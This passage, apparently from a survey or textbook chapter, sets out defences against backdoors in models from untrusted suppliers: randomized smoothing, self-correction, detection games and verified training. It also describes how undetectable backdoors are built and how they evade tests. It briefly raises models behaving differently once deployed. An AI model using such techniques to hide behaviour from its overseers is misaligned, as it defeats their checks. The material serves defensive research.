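Making an estimate ten times as precise takes a hundred times as many evaluations, while reducing the chance that it falls outside its error margin from one in 20 to one in a million takes only about four times as many. The bank has reason to reduce this chance, since a customer who can resubmit an application may keep trying until an estimate comes out unusually high. Estimation error also weakens the robustness bound. If each score can be off by 0.1, two scores whose true averages differ by 0.25 can appear to differ by 0.45.

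A small loan model may run 74,000 times in a second or less, but large image classifiers take much longer. *RRISE* (2026) cites a figure from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), who took about 110 seconds to certify one image on a single graphics card, using 100,000 noisy copies. Saremi and Srivastava point out that plain predictions need only about 100 copies if the classifier may decline to answer when the vote is close, but every prediction then takes 100 times as much computation as it would without smoothing.

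*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that a network with a built-in Lipschitz limit needs only one evaluation to give a robustness certificate, and that this certificate holds with certainty, whereas one from sampling holds only with high probability. But smoothing works on any model a supplier might deliver.

### Scores and yes-or-no answers

Theorem 7.1 covers regression, where a model outputs a bounded number, and does not carry over directly to yes-or-no answers. Its accuracy guarantee requires a ground truth that changes gradually. If the correct answer jumps from "no" to "yes" at some point, it has no finite Lipschitz constant, so the bound 2Lσ√d is infinite. The robustness guarantee still holds for a model that outputs only −1 and 1, because the average of its outputs changes gradually. But if the bank approves every loan with an average above 0, a tiny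 change may be enough to get an applicant with an average of −0.01 approved. The theorem therefore protects a decision only when the average is far enough from the threshold.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, dealt with classifiers directly. Their smoothed classifier takes a vote among the noisy copies and returns the most common answer. As Salman and colleagues restate the result, the winner cannot change while the input moves by less than

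R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where p_A is the share of copies that vote for the winner, p_B is the share for the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With only two possible answers, this simplifies to σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A).

The 2019 formula gives a much stronger guarantee when the votes are consistent. Suppose 99% of the copies vote "yes", so the average vote is 0.98, counting votes as 1 and −1. The constant in Theorem 7.1 guarantees that the majority stays the same for changes up to about 0.25σ, and the smaller constant extends this to 1.2σ. The 2019 formula gives 2.3σ, because it uses the fact that a nearly unanimous vote can change only slowly at first, whereas a single Lipschitz constant has to allow for the steepest slope anywhere. When 60% of the copies agree, the 2019 formula and the smaller constant both give about 0.25σ.

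Sampling also limits the 2019 certificates. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the bank cannot be sure that the true share is exactly 100%. Saremi and Srivastava calculate that the bank can then certify a distance of at most about 3.8σ, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of error. Ten billion copies, with a one-in-ten chance of error, would raise this limit only to about 6.2σ.

The two results also rest on different assumptions. The 2019 formula is valid even for a malicious model, but it gives a useful distance only where the model answers consistently on noisy copies of the input. A supplier could therefore deny the bank useful certificates by delivering a model that answers inconsistently. A certificate is also not evidence that the answer is correct. Brau and colleagues note that a model that is confidently wrong at an input is guaranteed to stay wrong nearby. The 2022 paper assumes that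 the correct scores change slowly and that inputs are evenly spread, which are facts about loans and applicants that the supplier does not control. It assumes nothing about how the model behaves near any particular input.

A bank that uses scores can also improve on the worst case by measuring how the model behaves. Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, proved that the smoothed score changes by less than ε as long as the input moves by less than

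R = σ·√(ln(1 + ε²/C)),

where C is the variance of the model's outputs on noisy copies of the input. In the worked example, with σ = 1 and ε = ¼, suppose these outputs have a standard deviation of 0.1. The protected distance then grows from 0.31 to about 1.4, which is enough to cover one flipped bit. If the bank also measures the slope of the smoothed score and finds that it is zero, a second formula from the same paper extends the distance to about 1.5. As with the 2019 certificates, a supplier can make the outputs vary a lot and so keep the distance short, but it cannot make the bank certify too much, provided that the outputs are bounded and the bank takes enough samples to estimate the variance reliably.

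Zhang and Frank criticise earlier regression certificates for guaranteeing that the smoothed score stays close to the original model's score at the same input. Their own certificate, like Theorem 7.1, compares smoothed scores with each other. This difference matters to a bank with an untrusted supplier, because on an altered application the key-holder chose the original model's score.

### Choosing the noise scale

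Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method has limits. To choose σ, the bank has to know how large a change the key-holder can make, and undetectability means that it can't learn this by examining the model. It may know for another reason, for instance because a photograph with larger changes would look odd to its staff. A trainer who knows σ can also design the backdoor to use a larger change than the noise covers. Adding more noise would cover that change too, but it reduces accuracy.

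A model loses less accuracy to added noise if its trainer has prepared it for noise of the same scale, but a bank that asks an untrusted supplier to do this has to reveal σ. The bank can instead clean up the noisy copies itself before passing them to the model. When Saremi and Srivastava tested this on handwritten digits with a simple linear classifier, the share of digits with a correct and certified answer at distance 0.5 rose from 71% to 88%. The robustness bound still applies, because the cleaning step and the model together are a function with bounded outputs.

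The theorem covers the worst possible model, and some backdoors fail with far less noise than it requires. The signature backdoor is one example, because any noise strong enough to change the digits of an application turns it into a new message, and a valid signature on a new message would be a forgery. Noisy copies of an altered application therefore almost never activate the backdoor, and the smoothed model scores the application as it would have if the supplier had been honest. A bank cannot rely on this in general, because a supplier who expects noise may be able to design a backdoor that withstands it.

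Smoothing does not help with the Fourier networks. Their key has a length of at least 2, so keeping it from changing the output by more than ¼ takes a noise scale of about 6.4, even with the smaller constant. But a shift of ½ is enough to scramble the features of such a network, and with 10,000 coordinates a noise scale of 0.005 moves the noisy copies that far. Noise more than a thousand times stronger would probably make the network give nearly the same score to everybody, backdoor or not. The accuracy half of the theorem does not rule this out, because it guarantees little unless the network is accurate throughout a large volume that includes the noisy copies.

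Real data do not fill a volume evenly either, so the bank can't rely on the bound 2Lσ√d and has to measure the smoothed model's accuracy on examples with known answers. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues say this is safe. The robustness guarantee holds for every σ and for all data, so if the bank has misjudged how its data are distributed, it loses accuracy, which it can measure, but not robustness.

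The bank can also try several noise scales and keep the largest one that leaves acceptable accuracy. By the same formula as before, about 740 labelled applications are enough to estimate the average error to within 0.1, with 95% confidence. If the bank draws 740 noisy copies of each application, it needs about 550,000 evaluations for each noise scale. The supplier must not have seen these applications, but the bank needs nothing else from the supplier. Later experiments measured how far added noise lowers accuracy in practice.

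### Inputs that the supplier picks in advance

Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan, who also co-wrote the 2022 paper, argue with colleagues in a 2024 paper that smoothing can work against adversarial examples but is not an effective defence against malicious backdoors. They point out that smoothing helps only if the model answers correctly on most points around the input. An attacker who cares about one particular input can make the model wrong on all the points around it, which makes the average wrong too. These points can be such a small share of all possible inputs that the model's overall accuracy hardly changes.

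This is consistent with Theorem 7.1. The first half of the theorem limits how much the score changes between neighbouring inputs, and in this attack the score hardly changes because it is wrong at all of them. The second half limits the average error over all inputs, and one small region adds almost nothing to that average. The two papers are about different backdoors. A service that slightly alters any customer's application needs the score to change abruptly near almost every input, and smoothing removes those abrupt changes. Smoothing can leave a secret whitelist in place, because the whitelist needs wrong answers only near a few people's inputs.

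Smoothing makes a whitelist less precise. By the overlap argument, a smoothed score cannot fall from 1 to 0 within a distance of less than about 1.25σ, so anyone whose application is that close to a favoured person's also benefits. When the number of coordinates d is large, probably no one else's application is that close, since even a typical noisy copy of the favoured application is about σ√d away.

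The difficulty comes from evaluating the model only at points near the input, because the supplier can guess where those points will be. For some tasks with a known structure, such as those where the correct scores follow a nearly linear rule, the 2024 paper avoids this difficulty by evaluating the model at random points far from the input and calculating the answer from the outputs.

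## Proofs about other defences that do not need to find the backdoor

The idea of querying a model at random points, instead of at the input in hand, comes from the theory of program checking. In the early 1990s, Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld studied how to get reliable answers from a program that is wrong on some unknown share of its inputs. Their method works for functions that are random self-reducible. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) defines a function f this way, roughly, if f(x) is easy to calculate from the values of f at a few other points, each random on its own.

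### Correcting a program that is often wrong

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, the 2024 paper by Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, illustrates the idea with a program that adds numbers modulo N (keeping only the remainder after division by N) and is wrong on 15% of inputs. Someone who wants x + y can pick two random numbers r and s, run the program on x + r and y + s, and subtract r and s from the answer. Whatever x and y are, the program's inputs are uniformly random, so it is wrong with probability 15%. If they do this 51 times with new random numbers and take the most common answer, the chance of an error is below one in 200,000.

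This works even if the program's author chose which 15% of sums the program gets wrong. If the author made it fail on one particular sum, the user never has to ask for that sum. The author cannot target the replacement questions either, because the user draws them after the program is finished. This is only a toy example, since anyone who can prepare these questions can already add.

Many tasks need several queries per round. Warmbrand gives a corrector for multiplication modulo R. It splits each factor into two random parts and queries the program for the four partial products. If the program is wrong on at most 1/16 of inputs, all four answers are right at least three quarters of the time. Reducing the corrector's error probability to β takes 12·ln(1/β) rounds, so an error probability of one in a million takes about 166 rounds, or 664 queries.

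The 2024 paper applies this to models from untrusted suppliers. The aim, which it calls mitigation, is to get good answers from a model that may contain a backdoor, without deciding whether it does. A global mitigator turns the delivered model into a new one, which the bank uses from then on. A local mitigator takes one input at a time and works out an answer for it. The guarantee has to hold for every model that is accurate enough on average, including the worst one a supplier could build. Both kinds of mitigator only query the model, so they also work on a model the bank rents. They rely on a fact about the ground truth, which the supplier does not control.

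### Rebuilding a whole model from its answers

The global result assumes that the ground truth is close to a "Fourier-heavy" function. Suppose an input is a string of n bits, each written as 1 or −1, and the answer is also 1 or −1. A parity χ_S multiplies together the bits in some set S. Every function of the input is a weighted sum of parities, and the weight of each one, called its Fourier coefficient, is its average agreement with the function:

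f̂(S) = E[f(x)·χ_S(x)], with x uniformly random.

For a function with values 1 and −1, the squares of all the coefficients add up to 1, so at most 1/τ² coefficients can have magnitude τ or more. A few large coefficients therefore completely determine a heavy function.

A supplier has little influence over large coefficients. If the delivered model disagrees with the ground truth on a share ε of all inputs, each coefficient moves by at most 2ε. Take a rule that approves a loan when at least two of three particular yes-or-no fields say "yes". For this rule

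f(x) = ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃,

which has four coefficients of size ½ and no others. If the model is wrong on 5% of inputs, those four still have size at least 0.4 in the model, while every other coefficient is at most 0.1.

The bank can find the large coefficients with an algorithm by Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin. According to *Approximating Sumset Size* (2021), it returns a list that contains every coefficient of size at least θ and none smaller than θ/2, except with a chosen failure probability δ. The list has on the order of 1/θ² entries, and the number of queries is polynomial in n, 1/θ and log(1/δ). With θ = 0.4, the list for the loan rule contains exactly the four correct parities. The bank can estimate each of their coefficients from the model's answers to within 0.1, plus a small sampling error. The rebuilt sum is off by at most about 0.4, and since the correct value is always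 1 or −1, its sign is right on every input, including any altered with a backdoor key.

The bank needs the supplier even though the rule is simple, because the bank does not know which fields matter and its own records are random examples, some with wrong labels. Researchers believe that finding a parity among many fields from such examples is hard, and the problem is closely related to Learning With Errors. It becomes easy for someone who can choose which inputs get labelled, and the bank can do this by running a mostly correct model on any inputs it likes.

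If the true rule has a coefficient of size below 2ε, however, the bank cannot tell whether it belongs to the rule or the supplier put it there. Likewise, when the ground truth follows a heavy function on all but 1% of inputs, rebuilding the heavy function gets that 1% wrong, even if the supplier's model had it right. The bank loses honest refinements together with the backdoor because it cannot tell them apart. *Some Applications of Coding Theory in Computational Complexity* describes the related use of the algorithm in learning, where the error has two sources: the small coefficients that the learner leaves out and imprecise estimates of the large ones.

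### Correcting one answer at a time

The local results in the 2024 paper apply when the inputs are made of real numbers and the ground truth is close to a linear or polynomial function. The local methods take less work than rebuilding the model, because the bank runs them only on the inputs it cares about.

If f is linear, then f(x) = f(x − q) + f(q) for every q, so the values of f at two random points give its value at x. No distribution is uniform over all the real numbers, so *Low Degree Testing over the Reals* (Arora, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2022) draws q from a normal distribution. The point x − q has nearly the same distribution as q only if x is close to the origin. The method therefore divides x by a number γ to bring it close enough, corrects the value of f there, and multiplies the result by γ.

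Suppose the model is wrong on 15% of normally distributed inputs with a standard deviation of 1, and the bank shrinks x to length 0.1. The shift changes any probability by at most about 4 percentage points, so the second answer is wrong at most 19% of the time. Both answers are right at least 66% of the time, so taking the majority over many draws of q gives the exact value.

That calculation treats each answer as either right or wrong, but most real models are slightly off everywhere. With 10,000 coordinates, a typical input has length 100, so γ is 1,000. If each answer is off by 0.001, the sum of two can be off by 0.002 and the final score by 2, which makes the score useless on a scale from −1 to 1. For answers with small errors, Arora and colleagues replace the majority with the median, but the error their test can tolerate still grows with the number of coordinates. The underlying statistical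 problem is to estimate an average when an adversary has corrupted some of the numbers, and the 2024 paper also proves a result about it.

For a polynomial of degree k, Arora and colleagues use evenly spaced points on a line through x:

f(x) = Σ (−1)^(i+1)·C(k+1, i)·f(x + iq), summed over i = 1, …, k + 1,

where C(k+1, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from k + 1. For a quadratic rule this is 3f(x + q) − 3f(x + 2q) + f(x + 3q). Each round takes k + 1 questions, and a majority is sure to work only if the model is wrong on less than 1/(2k + 2) of them. That is 25% for a linear rule but under 5% for degree 10. Small errors can also grow by a factor of 2^(k+1) − 1, which is 3 for a linear rule and 2,047 for degree 10. In practice, then, this is a method for low degrees.

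Correcting answers this way can save a lot of work when the degree is low. A cubic rule in 1,000 variables has about 168 million coefficients, and a bank would generally need at least that many labelled examples to fit it from scratch. Correcting one answer takes four questions per round, regardless of the number of variables.

### How this compares with smoothing

Unlike smoothing, self-correction needs no limit on how far the key-holder can move an input. An altered application is just another input, and the bank's queries about it are spread over the whole input space, so the key-holder cannot control them. The bank then gets the correct answer for the application as altered. Self-correction defeats a secret whitelist for the same reason, though a whitelist can survive smoothing.

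However, self-correction requires the bank to know much more about the task, because it needs an equation that links the correct answer at one input to the correct answers at others. Smoothing only needs correct scores that change slowly as the input changes, which many do at least roughly. A bank might have such an equation, since credit scores often come from nearly linear formulas, but nobody knows one for recognising pandas in photographs.

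The model must also be accurate on the questions, which are random strings or normal draws and seldom look like real applications. If a supplier delivered a model that did well on every real application but gave nonsense on random ones, the corrector would return nonsense too. The bank can't easily check for this with labelled data, since there is no fact about whether an applicant with random entries in every field would repay, but it can check whether the model's answers are consistent with one another. In the tests Warmbrand describes, the user checks that P(x₁) + P(x₂) = P(x₁ + x₂) for random x₁ and x₂, without knowing any correct answers. A program that always returns 0 passes this test, so the user also checks that adding 1 to the input adds 1 to the output.

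Smoothing also fails on unfamiliar points, but its noisy copies at least start from a real application. In most uses of machine learning, the assumptions behind self-correction are harder to meet than those behind smoothing. When they hold, self-correction gives a stronger guarantee than Theorem 7.1.

### When an attack can be repaired but not noticed

All of this is consistent with the backdoor being undetectable. If a bank rebuilds its model and compares the two versions on random inputs, the versions will disagree on a small share of the inputs, but the bank would expect the same if the original model had ordinary errors and no backdoor.

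Comparing the corrected answer with the delivered model's answer becomes informative once an altered input arrives. If the two differ, something is wrong with the model's answer, so for a classifier a method of repair is also a method of detection. *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, by Greg Gluch and Shafi Goldwasser (2025), studies a three-round exchange. A defender trains a model, an attacker sends inputs meant to fool it, and the defender responds by either flagging them (detection) or answering them well (mitigation). The paper proves that the two kinds of defence are equivalent for classification.

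The equivalence does not hold for generative tasks, such as writing text. One input has many acceptable outputs, so a difference between two outputs no longer shows that anything is wrong. Gluch and Goldwasser constructed two generative tasks in which the defender can mitigate but provably cannot detect. Mitigation needs far fewer examples than training did in the first task, and far less computing time in the second.

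The tasks are artificial, and the proofs need strong cryptographic tools, including a form of encryption that allows computation on encrypted data. The defender in this work also trained the model, so there is no dishonest supplier. The bank can therefore conclude only that a proof of undetectability, even for altered inputs as they arrive, does not rule out a repair.

### Catching a trigger as it arrives

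Christiano and colleagues asked in 2024 when a defender can flag the one input on which a model misbehaves. In their game, an attacker chooses a function f from a known class and then receives a trigger drawn at random from the ordinary inputs. The attacker must produce another function f* in the same class that disagrees with f on the trigger but agrees with it on all but a share ε of inputs. The defender sees a function and one input, and must decide whether they are f and an ordinary input or f* and its trigger. The class is defendable if the defender can usually tell which pair it has been given.

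The attacker has to work with a random trigger, as if the bank's supplier had to get a randomly chosen applicant approved. This randomness makes defence possible. An attacker who could pick the trigger would choose a point where honest functions in the class also behave unpredictably, so the defender would learn nothing from odd behaviour there.

With unlimited computing time, defendability depends mainly on the class's VC dimension D, the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every pattern of "yes" and "no". Take D such inputs, all equally likely, and let f answer randomly on them. If the attacker flips the answer on the trigger, the new pattern looks just as random, so no defender can do better than guess. This attack changes a share 1/D of the answers. Christiano and colleagues proved that, roughly, a defender can succeed if ε is much smaller than 1/D.

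Efficient defence is possible for any class that an efficient algorithm can learn from random examples. The defender labels fresh inputs with the suspect function, learns a new function from them, and raises an alarm if the two functions disagree on the input being checked. Suppose ε is one in a million, and learning to 99% accuracy takes 10,000 examples. The chance that the examples include any answer the attacker changed is then at most 1%. If they include none, they are the same as if f had labelled them, so the learned function matches f on a random trigger 99% of the time. Since f* gives a different answer from f on the trigger, the defender catches at least about 98% of triggers and raises a false alarm on about 1% of ordinary inputs.

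The paper gives decision trees as an example of a class that is easier to defend than to learn. A decision tree checks one field of the input after another until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. Suppose the inputs are uniformly random bits. The two trees f and f* disagree on every input that reaches the same leaf as the trigger in both trees, so these inputs make up at most a share ε of all inputs. If ε is small enough, at least one of the two leaves must be very deep in its tree. A random trigger seldom reaches a very deep leaf of f, because a tree of moderate size sends few inputs to such leaves. The deep leaf is therefore nearly always in f*, and the defender can detect the trigger by counting how many fields the tree checks before it reaches a leaf.

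At the other extreme, Christiano and colleagues used indistinguishability obfuscation to prove that no efficient defender succeeds for the class of all polynomial-size circuits. Large neural networks can simulate such circuits, so a defence for networks would have to use some further fact about how the networks were produced. Kaneko points to one such fact, that an attacker who can change only the labels of the training data never chooses the function directly, so the obstacle from obfuscation does not arise.

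Part of the motivation for this work is a worry that a model no one has tampered with might behave well during training and differently once deployed. Christiano and colleagues compare the inputs that would reveal this change to a backdoor's trigger. The analogy is limited because a behaviour that arises in training has no key-holder. Nobody can compute altered inputs on demand, and nobody has hidden a signature check or drawn the weights from a rigged distribution, so the proofs about planting backdoors do not show that such behaviour would be undetectable. The defender's guarantee does not show that it would be easy to find either, because it assumes a trigger drawn at random from known inputs, and the situations in which a deployed model might change its behaviour need not arise that way.

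### Verified training and control of the random numbers

A client can also try to prevent the backdoor instead of repairing its effects. In verified training, the supplier delivers the model with a cryptographic proof that an agreed training program produced it from agreed data. Checking the proof takes far less work than training. A supplier that added a signature check to the finished model would have no valid proof, because honest training would not have produced that model.

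The proof does not help if the supplier picks the random numbers. The Fourier backdoor comes from an honest run of the training program on rigged random weights, and the supplier in Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa's construction cheats in the same way. Testing the weights afterwards is a poor substitute for controlling them. Bogdanov and colleagues found an efficient test that gives some evidence of tampering in their construction, but its advantage is small, close to the limit that their theorem sets for any test.

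In 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues listed three remedies. The client can supply the random numbers as part of the input, the supplier can prove that it drew them correctly, or a group of servers, at least one of them honest, can generate them jointly. The third remedy uses coin-flipping. In the two-party version, the supplier first commits to a secret string that it cannot later change, the client announces its own string, and they combine the two bit by bit. The result is random if either string is random and independent of the other. Without the commitment, whoever went second could choose a string that gave any result they liked.

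If the supplier can restart training a thousand times and keep the run it prefers, an outcome with a one-in-a-million chance per run becomes available to it with a chance of about one in a thousand. The client should therefore fix the program, the data and the rule for turning random bits into weights before anyone draws the bits, and then allow only one run.

Random number generators have been a target before. For seven years, NIST recommended Dual_EC_DRBG as one of four generators, even though critics had publicly identified a possible backdoor in it. NIST withdrew it in 2014.

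A newer technique lets a client obtain random bits from a machine it does not trust. In *Certified randomness using a trapped-ion quantum processor* (Liu, Shaydulin and colleagues, 2025), the client sent random circuits to a 56-qubit quantum computer over the internet and demanded quick replies. The computer took about 2.2 seconds per circuit on average, while the Frontier supercomputer would have taken about 100 seconds to simulate one. The client checked 1,522 of the 30,010 replies on supercomputers. The score was 0.32, above the threshold of 0.3 that the researchers had set in advance, so they certified 71,313 random bits.

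That guarantee covers only a cheating server that mixes true quantum samples with classical simulation, and it rests on further assumptions. The number of certified bits is also small. A first layer with a million 32-bit weights needs 32 million bits, so the client would have to stretch the certified bits with a pseudorandom generator. But the client needs a small random seed of its own to create the circuits, and it could stretch that seed instead. Liu and colleagues think certified randomness is mainly useful when several parties who may distrust one another need proof that a number is fresh, which might describe many banks buying the same model. Even then, the supplier would still have to prove that it used the certified bits, because the certificate shows only that they are random.

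Goldwasser and colleagues note that verified training requires a proof that takes considerably more work to produce than the training itself. They regard it as a more serious limit that the method suits a client who knows exactly which program to run and lacks only the computers. A bank that hires a firm for its expertise lets the firm choose the program, and often the data, so a proof that the firm ran that program is little evidence that the program doesn't plant a backdoor. The 2022 paper leaves that case open.

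The bank's defences also depend on random numbers. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) reports that an attacker who influences the random number generator can defeat smoothing, and that NIST's standard randomness tests, with default settings, did not detect the attacks.

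## Experiments that build the proved constructions

Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that their backdoors exist, but did not try to make them practical. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 implemented the constructions in concrete models. Such experiments can show whether a key works and how much a backdoor reduces accuracy, but not that the backdoor is undetectable, because undetectability is a claim about every efficient test and an experimenter can run only a few.

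### Signature checks that protect the owner

The signature backdoor is the easiest to build, because it leaves the classifier unchanged and adds a separate circuit that verifies signatures. Ngo and colleagues used such a circuit to help a model's owner watermark the model, authenticate users and track unauthorised use. To watermark a model, the owner signs a set of trigger images and assigns a label to each. An auditor who receives the images and their signatures can submit them to a suspected copy. If the copy returns the assigned labels far more often than expected by chance, it probably contains the owner's circuit.

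Ngo and colleagues prove that nobody can sign new trigger images without the private key, even if they know the watermark exists. This follows from the security of the signature scheme rather than from experiments. The watermark still works if a thief changes the classifier's weights but keeps the circuit. Like the signature backdoor, it is lost if someone deletes the circuit or trains a new model on the original's answers to ordinary images. Ngo and colleagues suggest limiting queries and authenticating users as further safeguards.

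### A small Fourier network

Collins and colleagues built the Fourier backdoor in a network with 64 inputs and 1,200 random features. Their program does not search for a trigger. The backdoored network was 68.8% accurate and a clean one 68.4%, so the backdoor did not visibly reduce accuracy, though neither network is a good classifier. The true key reversed 87% of the answers in a first setting and over 99% in a later one, while a random key reversed about 49%.

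The mechanism therefore works in ordinary numerical software. But the figure for random keys also supports the objection that an attacker without the key can do as well as the key-holder in these networks. If each random key has a 49% chance of reversing an answer, and the chances are independent, then at least one of three random keys will reverse it 87% of the time, and at least one of seven over 99% of the time. Anyone with the weights can try random keys in private before altering an application, so in this network the key-holder avoids only a handful of attempts.

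Collins and colleagues also ran six statistical tests, some on the weights and some on the outputs, and none detected a difference between the backdoored network and a clean one. They say networks of this size have no established cryptographic hardness. They did not test smoothing, which would probably have ruined the network's accuracy before it stopped the key from working.

### What a passed test is worth

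If six tests fail to distinguish backdoored models from clean ones, the result applies only to those six tests, and it rules out only differences large enough to show up in the sample. Suppose an inspector runs a test on 100 clean and 100 backdoored models, and it flags about half of each. Chance alone can make the two rates differ by 14 percentage points, so the result would be compatible with an advantage of 0.1, which is far from negligible.

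General-purpose tests are also badly suited to this backdoor. Tests based on averages, variances or correlations will detect nothing, even if the key is quite easy to find.

In an experiment by Bogdanov and colleagues, every row of weights in a backdoored layer passed a standard test of normality, but anyone who summed the rows would have found the backdoor at once. Their construction makes the first layer send a secret vector almost to zero. The layer they tested had 100 inputs and 30 outputs, and the secret vector was all ones, so the weights in every row added up to almost exactly zero. A hundred honest normal draws typically add up to something around 10 or −10. The test missed this difference because it subtracts the row's average before measuring the skewness and the weight of the tails.

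Bogdanov and colleagues used a vector of ones for convenience, because the signs don't affect the attacks they were comparing. A real supplier would mix ones and minus ones, so an inspector would not know which weights to add and which to subtract.

The same experiment lies outside the range of Bogdanov and colleagues' proof. With 100 inputs and between 10 and 30 outputs, the formula in their theorem gives a backdoor strength of at most about 1,000, but they measured about a billion. They acknowledge that honest and backdoored models can't be statistically close at that strength, because honest layers so rarely contain such close collisions. They think it plausible that no efficient test could tell the models apart even so, but they leave that question open, along with how large the statistical distance is at any particular size.

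Cryptographers learned not to trust a random number generator just because it passes statistical tests. Rukhin, Soto and colleagues (2010) compiled NIST's tests and warned that no set of tests can certify a generator or replace a serious attempt to break it. Saarinen (2022), in *SP 800-22 and GM/T 0005-2012 Tests*, says the NIST tests may be harmful, because the weakest generators pass them easily, which gives their users false confidence.

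Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, prove a limit on detectors that don't know what kind of backdoor to look for. The attacker poisons part of the training data, and the detector may read the whole training set and even know exactly how clean data are distributed. If there are infinitely many possible examples, then for every such detector there is some combination of clean data and backdoor on which it does no better than random guessing. If the number is finite, reliable detection requires a training set at least roughly as large as the square root of that number. For 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images with 256 shades, that is more than 10⁹⁰⁰ training images. The result doesn't depend on cryptography, and it doesn't rule out detectors aimed at a particular type of backdoor, some of which work.

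A working detector's measured error rate may hold only for the models it was tested on. Pichler and colleagues observe that almost all studies of defences test only backdoored models and do not report how often the defences flag clean ones. The detector in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) caught every backdoor in the study, but at first it also flagged two of six clean models. Both had been trained with a quarter of the usual learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and the researchers had measured false alarms on only one training recipe. Rescaling the weights removed the false alarms in that sample.

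### A proof about large models and a network with 64 inputs

The undetectability theorems guarantee that an inspector's advantage becomes negligible as models grow without limit, but this may happen only when the models are very large. *Security in Quantum Cryptography* (2021) gives an extreme example of a protocol that meets the asymptotic definition of security but would always fail in practice. Its chance of failure is exponentially small once the users exchange at least 10^(10^10) signals, and 100% below that.

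The key for the network with 64 inputs may be small enough to find by exhaustive search. By the formulas in Theorem 6.3 with c = 3, a key for 64 inputs changes at most 4 coordinates and has length 4. There are about 635,000 ways to choose 4 coordinates out of 64, and for each choice, some tens of thousands of directions are enough to come close to every key of that length. An inspector would therefore have to check on the order of ten billion candidates against the 1,200 feature vectors, which a single graphics card can do in less than a day. This is a rough estimate for a key that follows the formulas, and the key Collins and colleagues used may differ. With a million inputs and a key of 100 coordinates, there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ ways to choose the coordinates alone.

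*Continuous LWE* gives a hardness theorem that requires the scale γ, which corresponds to the length of the key, to be at least 2√n in n dimensions. It also gives a simple algorithm that takes about e^(γ²) steps, ignoring constants. At γ = 2√n, the number of steps grows steeply with dimension, from around 9 million at n = 4 to about 10¹⁷⁴ at n = 100. The theorem holds in both cases, but this algorithm is impractical only at n = 100.

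Hardness also depends on the small errors in the equations, which give the layers their thickness. The same paper solves the problem efficiently when there are no errors. Thinner layers make the key more reliable but bring the problem closer to this easy case. The proof allows errors that shrink as fast as any fixed power of 1/n. This condition only describes how the errors shrink as n grows, so an inspector can't use it to decide whether the layers in a network of fixed size are thick enough.

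Asymptotic results can also mislead in the other direction, because an algorithm that is faster on large enough inputs can be slower at every size people use. In November 2026 Anthropic reported a quantum algorithm for some problems on structured lattices, which several post-quantum standards use. Its running time grows much more slowly than researchers had thought possible. But according to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), it needs far more computation than the best earlier attacks at the sizes in the current standards.

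Anthropic found no better attack on mainstream systems that use unstructured lattices, the kind the Fourier theorem relies on. The review group counts some of the other results as evidence that these systems are secure. Anthropic and OpenAI say the weaknesses they announced on 5 December are unrelated to this lattice work.

### Pretrained classifiers with noise in their weights

The other white-box construction from 2022 hides extra variance along a secret direction in the weights of a ReLU network. The backdoor is undetectable if sparse PCA is computationally hard. That network was a poor classifier, but in May 2026 Choudhary and colleagues applied the same idea to image classifiers that were already trained. They masked the change that creates the backdoor by adding random Gaussian noise, which they call dither, to the weights.

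Their proof compares the backdoored model with a clean model that has received the same kind of noise. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) object in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that this clean model is not the original one and that ordinary training does not produce such weights. Kalavasis and colleagues similarly counted an obfuscated network as honest. In both cases the theorem holds if the buyer accepts the unusual step as normal. A bank could refuse and ask for the weights as they came out of training, which an honest supplier could provide. A dishonest supplier would then have to hide the signal among trained weights without the noise, and the proof does not cover that case.

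Eggen and colleagues add that the proof requires ReLU activations, whereas many modern networks use smoother functions. Bogdanov and colleagues note that Choudhary and colleagues also ran extensive experiments. These experiments can show how well the backdoor works on real classifiers, but the claim that nobody can detect it still depends on the assumption that sparse PCA is hard.

The evidence for sparse PCA's hardness is much broader than a set of passed tests. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026) reports that, despite decades of effort, nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for planted cliques much smaller than √n. Results on whole families of methods, each containing infinitely many tests, support the conjecture that no efficient method exists. These families include algorithms that use only statistical averages and algorithms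 based on low-degree polynomials. An efficient method outside all of them could still exist, and the results concern large n.

In the 2022 ReLU version, even the proved guarantee is weaker than the standard one. Eggen and colleagues point out that an inspector's advantage tends to zero as the network grows, but is not negligible in the cryptographic sense. It may shrink so slowly that an inspector who examines many models gains a real advantage.

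### Backdoors along directions a network has already learned

Eggen and colleagues looked for a backdoor that needs neither added noise nor an unusual architecture. An image classifier turns each picture into a list of several hundred numbers before it picks a class. Each list is a point in a space, and pictures of different classes end up in different regions of it. The backdoor amplifies a direction in this space that leads from one class to another. The attacker pushes a picture along this direction by adding a faint pattern to it. The pattern only turns one chosen class into one other, so it gives the attacker less control than the 2022 keys.

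The experiments tested a convolutional network (ResNet18) and a Vision Transformer on photographs of everyday objects and on medical images of blood cells, skin lesions and tissue. They covered 16 combinations of model and class pair, each repeated ten times. The pattern succeeded on 85% to 100% of the pictures. In one case, the convolutional network labelled 98% of melanomas as dermatofibromas, which are harmless growths.

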